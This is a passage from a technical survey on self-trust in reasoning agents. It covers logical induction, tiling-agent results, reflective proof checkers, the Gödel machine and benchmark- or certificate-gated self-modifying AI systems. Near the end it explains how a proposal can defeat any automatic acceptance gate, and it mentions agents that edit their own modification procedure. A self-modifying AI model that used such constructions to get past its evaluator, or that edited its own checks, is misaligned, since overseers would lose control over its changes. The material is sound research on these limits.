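Continuity matters because some sentences are about the market itself, such as "this sentence's price on day n is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or more, no price would balance their orders. A trader with continuous orders has to buy less and less as the price approaches the point where it starts selling. The price then settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can compute which side it is on, so for large n the reasoner gives this sentence a probability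 of about 0.5.

A logical inductor can also come to believe theorems before its theorem prover has proved them. Suppose a fast program generates theorems φ₁, φ₂ and so on, whose shortest proofs get longer and longer. The price of φₙ on day n approaches $1, although the prover may not reach φₙ until much later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones. The reasoner trusts the new theorems because of the program's track record, without any soundness axiom.

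### The self-trust theorem

To get a probabilistic version of □φ → φ, we can replace "φ is provable" with "I will later give φ a high probability". Roughly, we want

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

In words, if the reasoner learned that it would later assign φ a probability above p, it would now assign φ a probability of at least about p.

The exact theorem is slightly weaker. Let Pₙ be the prices on day n, Eₙ the expected values they imply, and f(n) a later day given by a rule that is easy to compute. For any sentences φₙ, thresholds pₙ and positive margins δₙ that an efficient program can generate,

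Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Iₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Iₙ).

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Iₙ is 0 if the price of φₙ on the later day f(n) is at most pₙ, 1 if that price exceeds pₙ by at least δₙ, and rises steadily in between.

For example, suppose the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.25 today. It also sees a 20% chance that its later probability will be clearly above 0.95, and otherwise expects it to be below 0.95. The right side of the inequality is then 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so at least 0.19 of the 0.25 must come from the cases in which its later probability is high. If the reasoner learned that it was in one of those cases, its probability for φ would rise to at least 0.19/0.2 = 0.95. The remaining 80% of cases contribute at most 0.06 of the 0.25, so the probability of φ in those cases is at most 0.06/0.8 = 0.075.

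A logical inductor also expects its later probability to equal its present one on average, but this is not enough for trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure that its later self will give φ probability 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The average later probability is still 0.5. But with a threshold of 0.95, the left side of the inequality is 0 and the right side is 0.475, so the self-trust theorem rules out these beliefs in the long run.

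The theorem holds because traders can compare today's prices with later ones. On day f(n), the reasoner knows its own price for φ almost exactly, so it values a contract that pays 1(φ) · I at about that price times I. If today's value were predictably lower, a trader could keep buying such contracts early and selling them later. Today's value must therefore be close to the expected value of the later price times I. Since I is positive only when the later price exceeds p, that expected value is at least p times the expected value of I.

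The gradual slope in I handles sentences like "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the reasoner learned that the later price would be exactly 0.5, it would know that the sentence is false and should lower its probability to 0. Under the simple version of self-trust, it would wrongly defer to its later self. If it learns only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, it still can't tell which side of 0.5 the price will be on, so it should assign the sentence a probability of about 0.5. A small loss of precision avoids the paradox, as in Armstrong's argument about Löb's theorem.

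### No guarantee on any particular day

The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left side shrinks towards zero as n grows, but it gives no bound for any particular day. On day one million, the reasoner in the example could still give the left side the value 0 instead of 0.19. If we replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because each trader could make only a limited profit from those days.

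We also cannot compute in general how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for the prices of theorems. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem φ and any small margin, a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable, which no program can do for a theory like PA. We would search for a proof while checking whether the price is still too low after the computed day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence approaches a limit below $1.

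An agent that must act today therefore cannot use the theorem to show that today's self-trust is reasonable. The theorem also covers only later prices from the same program, so an agent that replaces the program with a supposedly better one needs another reason to trust the new prices.

### What the reasoner believes about consistency

Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, a logical inductor for PA assigns some probability to the claim that no PA proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction. If PA is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for claims about other consistent theories, even ones as strong as ZFC.

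A reasoner could achieve this much by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists a series of them, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by day n.

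A logical inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent, meaning that no PA proof of any length reaches a contradiction. PA proves neither this sentence nor its negation, and a logical inductor's probability for such a sentence approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, which need not be high.

The designer can settle the question by conditioning the inductor on the consistency of PA, which gives a logical inductor for PA plus that axiom. This is another way of moving from T to a stronger theory. But the designer can just as easily condition on "PA is inconsistent", which gives a logical inductor for the unsound theory U. That reasoner becomes certain that PA contains a contradiction, while becoming ever more confident that no proof of a contradiction fits within f(n) symbols.

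### From trusting beliefs to trusting decisions

An agent may trust its future beliefs and still want to control its future actions. Demski and colleagues therefore define trust in terms of action, saying that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other. The two may be the same agent at different times, or a person and an AI. Whether an agent counts as trusting another depends on which modifications are available. For example, an agent that can only destroy its successor or leave it alone may count as trusting a fairly bad successor.

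Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what it now knows. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on the result sees only a $10 loss on heads and refuses, so its earlier self has a reason to modify it. An updateless agent pays, so its earlier self has no such reason.

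UDT 1.0, the version relevant here, chooses one response at a time. When it observes o, it picks the act a with the highest expected utility given "I respond to o with a", using its original probabilities. This can go wrong when the best response to one observation depends on its responses to others. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, pressing red is worth $5q and pressing green is worth $10(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is above 2/3, although two greens would be better. An agent with this problem would have a good reason to modify itself.

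### From self-modification to leaving the later agent alone

Demski and colleagues' first result for UDT 1.0 simply assumed such problems away. Their Theorem 3 tries to derive trust from what the agent knows about its own way of choosing. Suppose that the agent can now perform an act m, which forces it to respond to some later observation with b. Let m̂ be an act that looks like m from outside but modifies nothing, such as a robot pretending to rewire itself. The theorem has five assumptions:

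- A self-modifying act changes exactly one response, which is to a different observation, and cannot force another self-modification (Limited Self-Modification).
- Doing m is worth exactly as much as doing m̂ in the case where the agent would later choose b anyway (Fine-Grained Fairness).
- Suppose the agent's own calculation of the best pair of present and later acts determines its later act. With a suitable present act, this is worth at least as much as the best pair (Faith in Joint Argmax; "argmax" means the option with the highest value).
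- The agent is certain that the later act that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair (Action Coordination).
- The agent is certain that it chooses whichever act looks best (Knowledge of Decision Procedure).

Let V(…) be the agent's expected utility given the acts in the brackets. In the chain below, a ranges over present acts that modify nothing, and c ranges over all later acts.

| Line | Value | Why |
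|---|---|---|
| 1 | V(m) | the value of modifying the later agent |
| 2 | = V(m̂ now, b later) | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 3 | ≤ the highest V(a now, b later) | m̂ is one of the acts a |
| 4 | ≤ the highest V(a now, c later) | b is one of the acts c |
| 5 | ≤ the highest V(a now, the later act from the best pair) | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 6 | = the highest V(a now, the later act that looks best) | Action Coordination |
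| 7 | = the highest V(a now) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

So modifying the later agent is never better than the best act that leaves it alone. Up to line 4, the later act is a specific act, such as "turn left". From line 5 on, the agent knows the later act only as whatever a certain calculation will select. The agent can therefore approve its later self without working out what that self will do, as the Vingean principle requires.

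### Whether Faith in Joint Argmax assumes the conclusion

The step from line 4 to line 5 is the difficult one. Suppose the agent will have to choose one of ten chess moves. By its present estimates, move 7 gives a 90% chance of winning and every other move gives 40%. But the agent has not compared the moves yet, and sees only a 50% chance that its later calculation will select move 7. If it leaves the choice open, it might put its chance of winning at 65%. Forcing move 7 immediately looks much better, so the agent doesn't trust its later self.

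Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this case by requiring the agent to value the open choice at 90% or more. An agent that knew all its own estimates exactly would meet this requirement automatically, because it would know that the calculation selects move 7. The requirement is demanding for an agent that has not done the calculation. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

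The assumption is also close to the conclusion. Under Limited Self-Modification, a modification can only replace an open choice with a specific act. Trusting the later agent therefore means valuing the open choice at least as highly as any specific act one could force, which is nearly the same as Faith in Joint Argmax. The theorem reduces self-trust to a belief about one's own calculations, but does not explain how a limited agent could come to hold that belief. In the proof-based model, the parent needed a similar belief, that whatever its successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem made that belief useless or inconsistent. Löb's theorem does not refute Faith in Joint Argmax, which is about expected utility, but Demski and colleagues do not show that a limited agent can satisfy it.

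Faith in Joint Argmax is also one-sided, because an agent that overrates its later choices satisfies it as well as an accurate one does. If the agent is sure that it will find a winning move, it will refuse to force move 7 even if its later calculation will select a blunder. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent does not constrain its later choices, but these conditions do not guarantee that those choices will be good.

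Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches and call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They also point out that the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations. The probabilistic reflection principle could help make these expectations consistent, but no program can compute the probabilities it requires.

Logical induction seems a natural replacement because a logical inductor can be computed and learns about its own probabilities, but it raises two problems for an updateless agent. First, the agent acts on its original probabilities, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so the agent would have to ignore most of its original opinions about mathematics while keeping the commitments that make updatelessness useful. Second, if the agent's "observation" is its whole list of current probabilities, a sentence describing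 that list is far longer than any sentence on it, so the agent has no probability for its own situation. Demski and colleagues describe a modification by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the second problem, and leave the rest open.

### Allowing for an error

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption by letting the agent undervalue the open choice by up to ε. The proof then shows that a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary act by at most ε. The error stays within ε because the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once and its other steps are equalities. In the chess example, ε would have to be 25 percentage points, so the result alone allows a strong preference for modification.

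The paper therefore replaces the fixed agent with one that learns from many rounds of decisions, and argues that the error averages out to zero in the long run. The same holds for errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure. But an average can approach zero even if the errors never stop. If the agent badly misjudges its later self in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes a thousand such errors in the first million rounds, an average of 0.001 per round.

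One version of the result also requires that a single present act be best whatever the agent does later, and that the probabilities of its later acts not depend on its present act. Another version drops these conditions but requires the agent to keep trying every combination of present and later acts, at a rate that falls towards zero. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the agent can do this without modifying itself, since performing m̂ now and b later is worth the same as m.

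This is a reasonable way for an agent to learn how good its choices are when the same kind of decision recurs. But an agent may build a successor only once, and the paper acknowledges that a one-step agent cannot use the version based on exploration. The proofs also assume that the earlier and later agents share one set of probabilities. The case that matters most for an agent building a successor, where the successor has its own probabilities, remains open.

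### Trusting arguments that are not proofs

Logical inductors learn which kinds of claims tend to be true. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a reasoner that can also judge the merits of an argument that falls short of a proof.

The main example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", we can treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. This predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, which grows without limit. The same argument predicts infinitely many primes that differ by 1, until we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For twin primes, the known corrections only raise the estimate by about 30%.

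A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a statement and a set of such arguments and returns a probability. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict without a proof, an estimator always gives an answer, which may change when another argument is added. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including respect for proofs and indifference to irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator that has all six.

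Suppose an agent with a good estimator learns that a helper has an argument for φ that the agent has not seen. Christiano and colleagues think that Löb's theorem does not seem to apply here, and that an estimator could plausibly trust itself. The end of Löb's proof relies on T being able to prove that L is provable once it has proved L, and no later discovery can undo this. An estimator, however, may give L a high probability on one set of arguments and a low one on a larger set, so the existence of an argument that makes L likely does not determine how likely L is. Christiano and colleagues give the example of ZFC, which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. An estimator that accepts every proof in ZFC could still find ZFC's consistency very likely. But nobody has built a good estimator yet, so there is no definite system to which we can try to apply Löb's proof.

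The agent should also ask how the helper chose the argument. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the agent's estimate for their sum is 0. A valid proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate less accurate. This can happen by chance, but a helper that wants to mislead the agent can usually find true and valid arguments that do so.

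Even with honest helpers, an estimator cannot always defer to itself. Suppose that, given a set of arguments S, it assigns 0.3 to the sentence "given S, the estimator assigns this sentence a probability below 1/2". The record of that calculation proves the sentence, so an estimator that respects proofs should raise its probability to 1 instead of deferring to the earlier estimate. A self-trust principle for estimators has to make an exception for such sentences, as the logical inductor's theorem does by replacing a sharp cutoff on the later price with a gradual one.

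## Self-extension in working provers and self-modifying programs

Nobody has built a good heuristic estimator, but some working programs extend their own rules of proof, and others rewrite their own code. None of them needs a self-trust axiom. Some proof checkers accept a new rule only with a proof that it yields no new theorems, and in most self-modifying programs, code that the program cannot edit evaluates the changes.

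### Adding rules to a proof checker

A proof checker that accepts only tiny logical steps is easy to trust but tedious to use. Deriving (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² from the axioms takes many steps that a short algebra program could skip. Davis and Schwartz (1977 report; 1979 journal article) describe a checker that can add such a program to its rules.

Their checker works in a strong set theory and keeps a library of theorems and a list of rules. To add a rule, the user has to supply a proof of a "justifying sentence":

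for every step that the new rule permits, if the premises are theorems, then so is the conclusion.

To add a rule to the proof checker, a user must first prove that the rule yields only theorems, meaning sentences provable with the checker's present rules, including any that users added earlier. The checker verifies this proof like any other and then installs the rule. Davis and Schwartz prove that, however many rules users add this way, the checker never accepts a sentence that its original version could not have proved. The new rules only shorten proofs. For example, a user can prove an algebraic identity in one step if a new rule covers it.

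Their proof assumes that the original system is 1-consistent. When the new rule permits a conclusion φ, the justifying sentence lets the checker prove only □φ, the statement that φ is a theorem. We need 1-consistency to conclude from this that φ really has a proof. The system can't prove its own 1-consistency, because its own consistency would follow.

The safeguard works only if the original system is 1-consistent. Suppose the system were like U, which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. It would prove that every sentence is a theorem, so it would prove the justifying sentence for any rule, including "conclude 0 = 1 from anything". Installing that rule would make the checker inconsistent. Users therefore have to trust the original system before they extend it.

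### Whether provers need reflection

Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, calls this kind of extension computational reflection. Logical reflection, by contrast, adds axioms such as the soundness schema, which make new theorems provable.

Even computational reflection can go wrong if a rule covers proofs that use the rule itself. Let □* describe provability in a system that includes the rule "from □*φ, infer φ". By describing one use of the rule, the system can prove

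□*□*φ → □*φ

for every φ. By Löb's theorem it then proves □*φ, and the rule yields φ, so every sentence is a theorem. One version of the theorem prover Nuprl avoids this by giving each use of the rule a level. A use at level 5 accepts only proofs that use the rule at levels below 5.

Harrison doubted that provers needed reflection at all. The alternative comes from LCF, a prover built in Edinburgh in the 1970s. In such a system, a theorem is a special type of data that only a few primitive rules (eight in the prover HOL) can create. Users may write any program to search for proofs, without proving anything about it. A faulty program may fail to find a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem, because every theorem must come from the primitive rules.

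Harrison found little evidence for critics' claim that this method is hopelessly slow for large proofs. He gave the example of two long sums that contain the same terms in a different order. A special-purpose program could sort both lists and compare them. A program limited to the primitive rules can follow the same plan, and its running time grows at the same rate, though each step takes longer. Some theorems have only extremely long proofs. For any computable limit, there is a true and provable sentence equivalent to "every proof of this sentence is longer than the limit". But Harrison knew of no such example from ordinary mathematics.

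Even after a new rule is verified, the code that the computer runs can also behave differently from the function in the proof. The logic of NQTHM, which Harrison described as the only major practical prover to have used reflection, covers whole numbers of any size. The programming language it ran on had a largest integer, and arithmetic beyond it silently gave wrong answers. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who wrote NQTHM, had to write a special addition function that stopped with an error instead.

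Reflection has since become more useful in practice. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, note that it was instrumental in the machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq. In this style of proof, the user proves once that if a certain program returns "true" for a formula, the formula holds. The checker then runs the program as part of checking a proof. The user's theorem is about an ordinary function, not provability, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

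### Replacing the whole checker

The Milawa prover extends the idea of Davis and Schwartz from single rules to the entire checker. In *Designing a trustworthy, extensible proof checker for formal systems verification* (2006), its designer, Jared Davis, aimed for a prover that could follow large steps while users had to trust only a small amount of code. Milawa switches to a new checker when the user supplies a proof, accepted by the current checker, that the current checker can already prove everything the new one accepts. The switch only shortens proofs, and the evidence that the original checker is sound comes from another prover, HOL4, which Davis and Magnus Myreen used in 2014 to verify Milawa down to the machine code.

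An agent that replaces itself needs more than this. It has to conclude that its new version is safe, not merely that "the new version is safe" is provable. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore implemented a soundness schema for higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL4. They work with two copies of the logic, an inner one that they reason about and an outer one that they reason in:

1. In the outer logic, they assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that it provides a model of set theory.
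2. Inside this model, every theorem of the inner logic is true. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, supply the soundness proof.
3. For any given φ, a program constructs a HOL4 proof that φ means the same inside the model as outside it.
4. So if the inner logic proves φ, then φ holds.

Most of the work went into the third step, because φ may use any user-defined types and constants. The program has to rebuild each definition inside the model.

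The result is □φ → φ for every φ that does not mention the large type. Here □ means provability in ordinary HOL, which cannot use the assumption about the cardinal. The outer logic therefore corresponds to T₁ and ordinary HOL to T, and the outer logic proves reflection only for ordinary HOL. This kind of reflection adds strength, because with the assumption the outer logic proves that ordinary HOL is consistent, which HOL cannot prove on its own.

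Fallenstein and Kumar then consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an update. If every update must keep the same replacement mechanism, one use of the soundness schema is enough. If an update may change the mechanism, the system has to trust a chain of later proofs, and each proof seems to require one more inaccessible cardinal than the one after it.

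Their solution is to count. Let LCA(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals of increasing size, and let Safe(t, v) mean that program v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof in HOL of

for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

From the existence of this proof, the outer logic derives

for every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

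The extra cardinal is not a problem, because installing v also counts as an update. If every permitted v is safe for t updates, the current system is safe for t + 1. So LCA(t + 1) implies that the current system is safe for t + 1 updates. This statement has the same form as the requirement on v, and the developers of v can use the same argument for its successors. T_κ works similarly, with each agent's guarantee one step shorter than the previous agent's.

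A guarantee for any number of updates requires LCA(t) for every t. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity, would provide this, and set theorists often assume it. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principle but left the self-replacing system for later.

### Lean, Rocq and proofs written by AI

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), two of the main proof assistants today, send every finished proof to a kernel, a comparatively small program that users have to trust. Researchers have tried to verify these kernels with the same provers. In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) verified a checker for a large part of Coq's logic in Coq itself. They had to assume that every computation in the logic terminates. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Coq could not have proved it. In *Lean4Lean*,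 Carneiro (2024) wrote a checker for Lean in Lean and began to verify it. These projects guard against programming errors in the kernel, but they don't prove within the logic that the logic is sound.

Mathematicians now rely on such kernels to check proofs written by AI. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems as Lean proofs. A reader of these proofs does not need the principle "if the AI has proved φ, then φ", because the kernel checks each proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The method also requires a complete proof for every claim, so it does not help an agent that has to rely on conclusions its successor has not yet reached.

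### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that uses proof to decide how to rewrite itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts with an ordinary problem solver and adds a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the program's own initial code. The searcher looks for a piece of code, called *switchprog*, together with a proof of

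"running *switchprog* now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is".

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs *switchprog*, which may rewrite any part of the program, including the searcher. The alternative is to keep searching, so the proof also has to show that it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

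The design depends on the axioms being sound, since a machine with false axioms could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The machine cannot have its own soundness as an axiom, because its theory would then be T*, which is inconsistent. Instead, it acts on each proof it finds. A designer who trusts the axioms can therefore trust each rewrite, just as someone who trusts T can trust an agent that acts only on proofs in T.

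The proof is hard to find. Most useful rewrites leave a program that will rewrite itself again, and its expected utility depends on those later rewrites. If the new program keeps the same axioms, then to show that its later rewrites will help, the machine has to infer "this rewrite is useful" from "the axioms prove that this rewrite is useful", which is the step that causes the Löbian obstacle.

The machine can prove that a rewrite is useful without trusting its later proofs if the rewrite's immediate gain is larger than any loss that later rewrites could cause. A machine with a finite lifetime could also, in principle, work out in advance every proof it might find, but this would take at least as long as the search itself.

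Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, and remarks that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". I think humans may be able to do more. A person who believes that the axioms are sound can add that belief as a new axiom, as in the move from T to T₁, and may then see that a rewrite is good when the machine cannot.

### Benchmarks in place of proof

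Existing self-modifying systems don't require such proofs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that these systems rely on benchmark scores or statistical estimates instead.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced the best-known example, a language-model coding agent that treats changing its own code as another coding task. The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it selects some as parents, has them modify their own code, and tests the results on programming problems. It adds the new agents that still work as coding agents to the archive and discards the rest. A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to be kept, because a mediocre agent may have a better descendant. Over a run, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test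 in several programming languages.

These are large gains, but the benchmark is the only evidence for them. The agents also cannot change the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive, so the system never has to evaluate changes to that procedure.

A coding score measures only how good an agent is now. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, therefore judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's requirement, which also counts the value of later rewrites, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates that value from test results.

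### Statistical certificates

Benchmark scores are noisy, so a program that tries many changes will sometimes accept a useless one by chance. The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the probability that this ever happens. Wu and colleagues compare the old and new versions on fresh test cases, and one of their tests works like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and keeps betting that the new version will do better on the next case. If the new version is no better on average, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, so the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. To accept a change with an error probability of at most 2.5%, the system waits until the wealth reaches $40.

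The permitted error shrinks with each attempt so that the total stays within its limit. If the limit is 5%, the kth attempt can use 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first attempt and about 0.83% for the second.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical task whose exact scores they knew. They ran each policy 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes per run:

| Policy | Runs that accepted a non-improving change | Final score | Test pairs per run |
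|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a quick test on eight cases | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Confirm each change at a fixed 5% error level | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The certificates prevented mistakes, but they needed almost nine times as many tests as the quick policy. In this experiment, the shared error limit was no better than confirming each change separately. When the task demanded more precise answers, even the quick policy made no mistakes, so the certificates only added tests.

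In simulations with noisier effects, the shared limit cut the proportion of runs with a mistaken acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that did nothing. It also rejected more of the useful changes, which lowered the final scores.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier with this method. The system accepted a first change, which raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4% to 77.4%. It then rejected a second change that had gained 0.4 percentage points in development, because the gain disappeared in 25,000 fresh comparisons. This shows that the procedure can run, but two decisions are little evidence of its long-run error rate. The 2026 revision also corrects the gain reported earlier for another image task, CIFAR-100. The original 5.51 percentage points was measured against a different baseline, and a matched comparison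 gives 1.54.

A system can keep changing itself forever within its risk allowance only if the evidence keeps getting stronger. Suppose no test result is ever more than 1,000 times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. If the chance of accepting a useless change is at most α, the chance of accepting a real improvement is at most 1,000α. With a total allowance of 5%, the expected number of accepted changes over an unlimited future is therefore at most 50. Wu and colleagues prove in general that a system with this kind of limit on its evidence eventually stops changing, much as an agent with a finite stack of theories runs out of successors it can approve.

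### What an automatic gate cannot do

These systems all have a gate, a program that decides whether to accept a proposed change. Moser and colleagues showed that no gate that always halts can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their argument uses an update that makes the gate's decision about it wrong.

An easier task for the gate would be to pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, rather than judge every update. Moser and colleagues show that this is impossible too. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and an improvement would output 1. The first proposal on the list runs the gate, then outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if not. None of the other proposals is an improvement. If the gate picks the first proposal, that proposal outputs 0 and so is not an improvement. Otherwise the proposal outputs 1, and the gate has missed the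 only improvement on the list.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes such a proposal harder to write, but the proposal still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones.

The Gödel machine accepts only proved improvements, and Moser and colleagues explain why this rule must exclude infinitely many real ones, however strong the machine's axioms are. In their example, an update is an improvement if it outputs 1 and the current program does not. The current program may fail to output 1 because it runs forever, and no program can list all the programs that run forever, so no program can list all the improvements. But a program can list every provable improvement by trying all possible proofs, so some improvements must have no proof. There must be infinitely many of these, because a program could store a finite number of them and add them to its list, which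 would then be complete.

Time limits remove the contradiction. Suppose a program scores only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate tests a finite list of proposals by running each for T steps. The gate itself then takes more than T steps, so a proposal that runs the gate inside itself can't finish in time and scores nothing. This gate finds an improvement in the time-limited score whenever the list contains one, but it guarantees nothing about the score without the limit.

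The true score may fall while the time-limited score rises. We can illustrate an example from Moser and colleagues with ten tasks. The first program solves all ten but always exceeds the time limit, so its time-limited score is 0. The first update solves one task quickly, gives up on another, and still solves the other eight slowly. Its time-limited score is 1, although it solves only nine tasks. Each further update makes the same trade. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and the rest not at all, so its time-limited score has risen from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from ten to five.

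A statistical certificate would not prevent this, because every update really improves the score that the certificate covers. The example also involves no attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss if the limit is long enough.

This limit on gates has a different source from the Löbian obstacle. It applies to any program that always halts and has to judge every possible update, whatever axioms it uses, if any. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, and it stops an agent from approving even a successor that nobody designed to defeat the agent. Stronger axioms let a parent that reasons in T+1 approve a successor that reasons in T, but no axioms let a gate accept all the real improvements and nothing else. A time limit makes the gate's task possible, but Critch's bounded version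 of Löb's theorem still applies to reasoners limited to proofs of bounded length.

A program with a fixed gate avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to prove that the gate is right. Some designers have begun to give up the fixed gate. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Wu and colleagues do not let their system edit its evaluator, the code that issues certificates, or the record of the remaining risk. A certificate issued under the old rules does not justify changing those rules, so a new evaluator would need a separate argument that its verdicts are valid.
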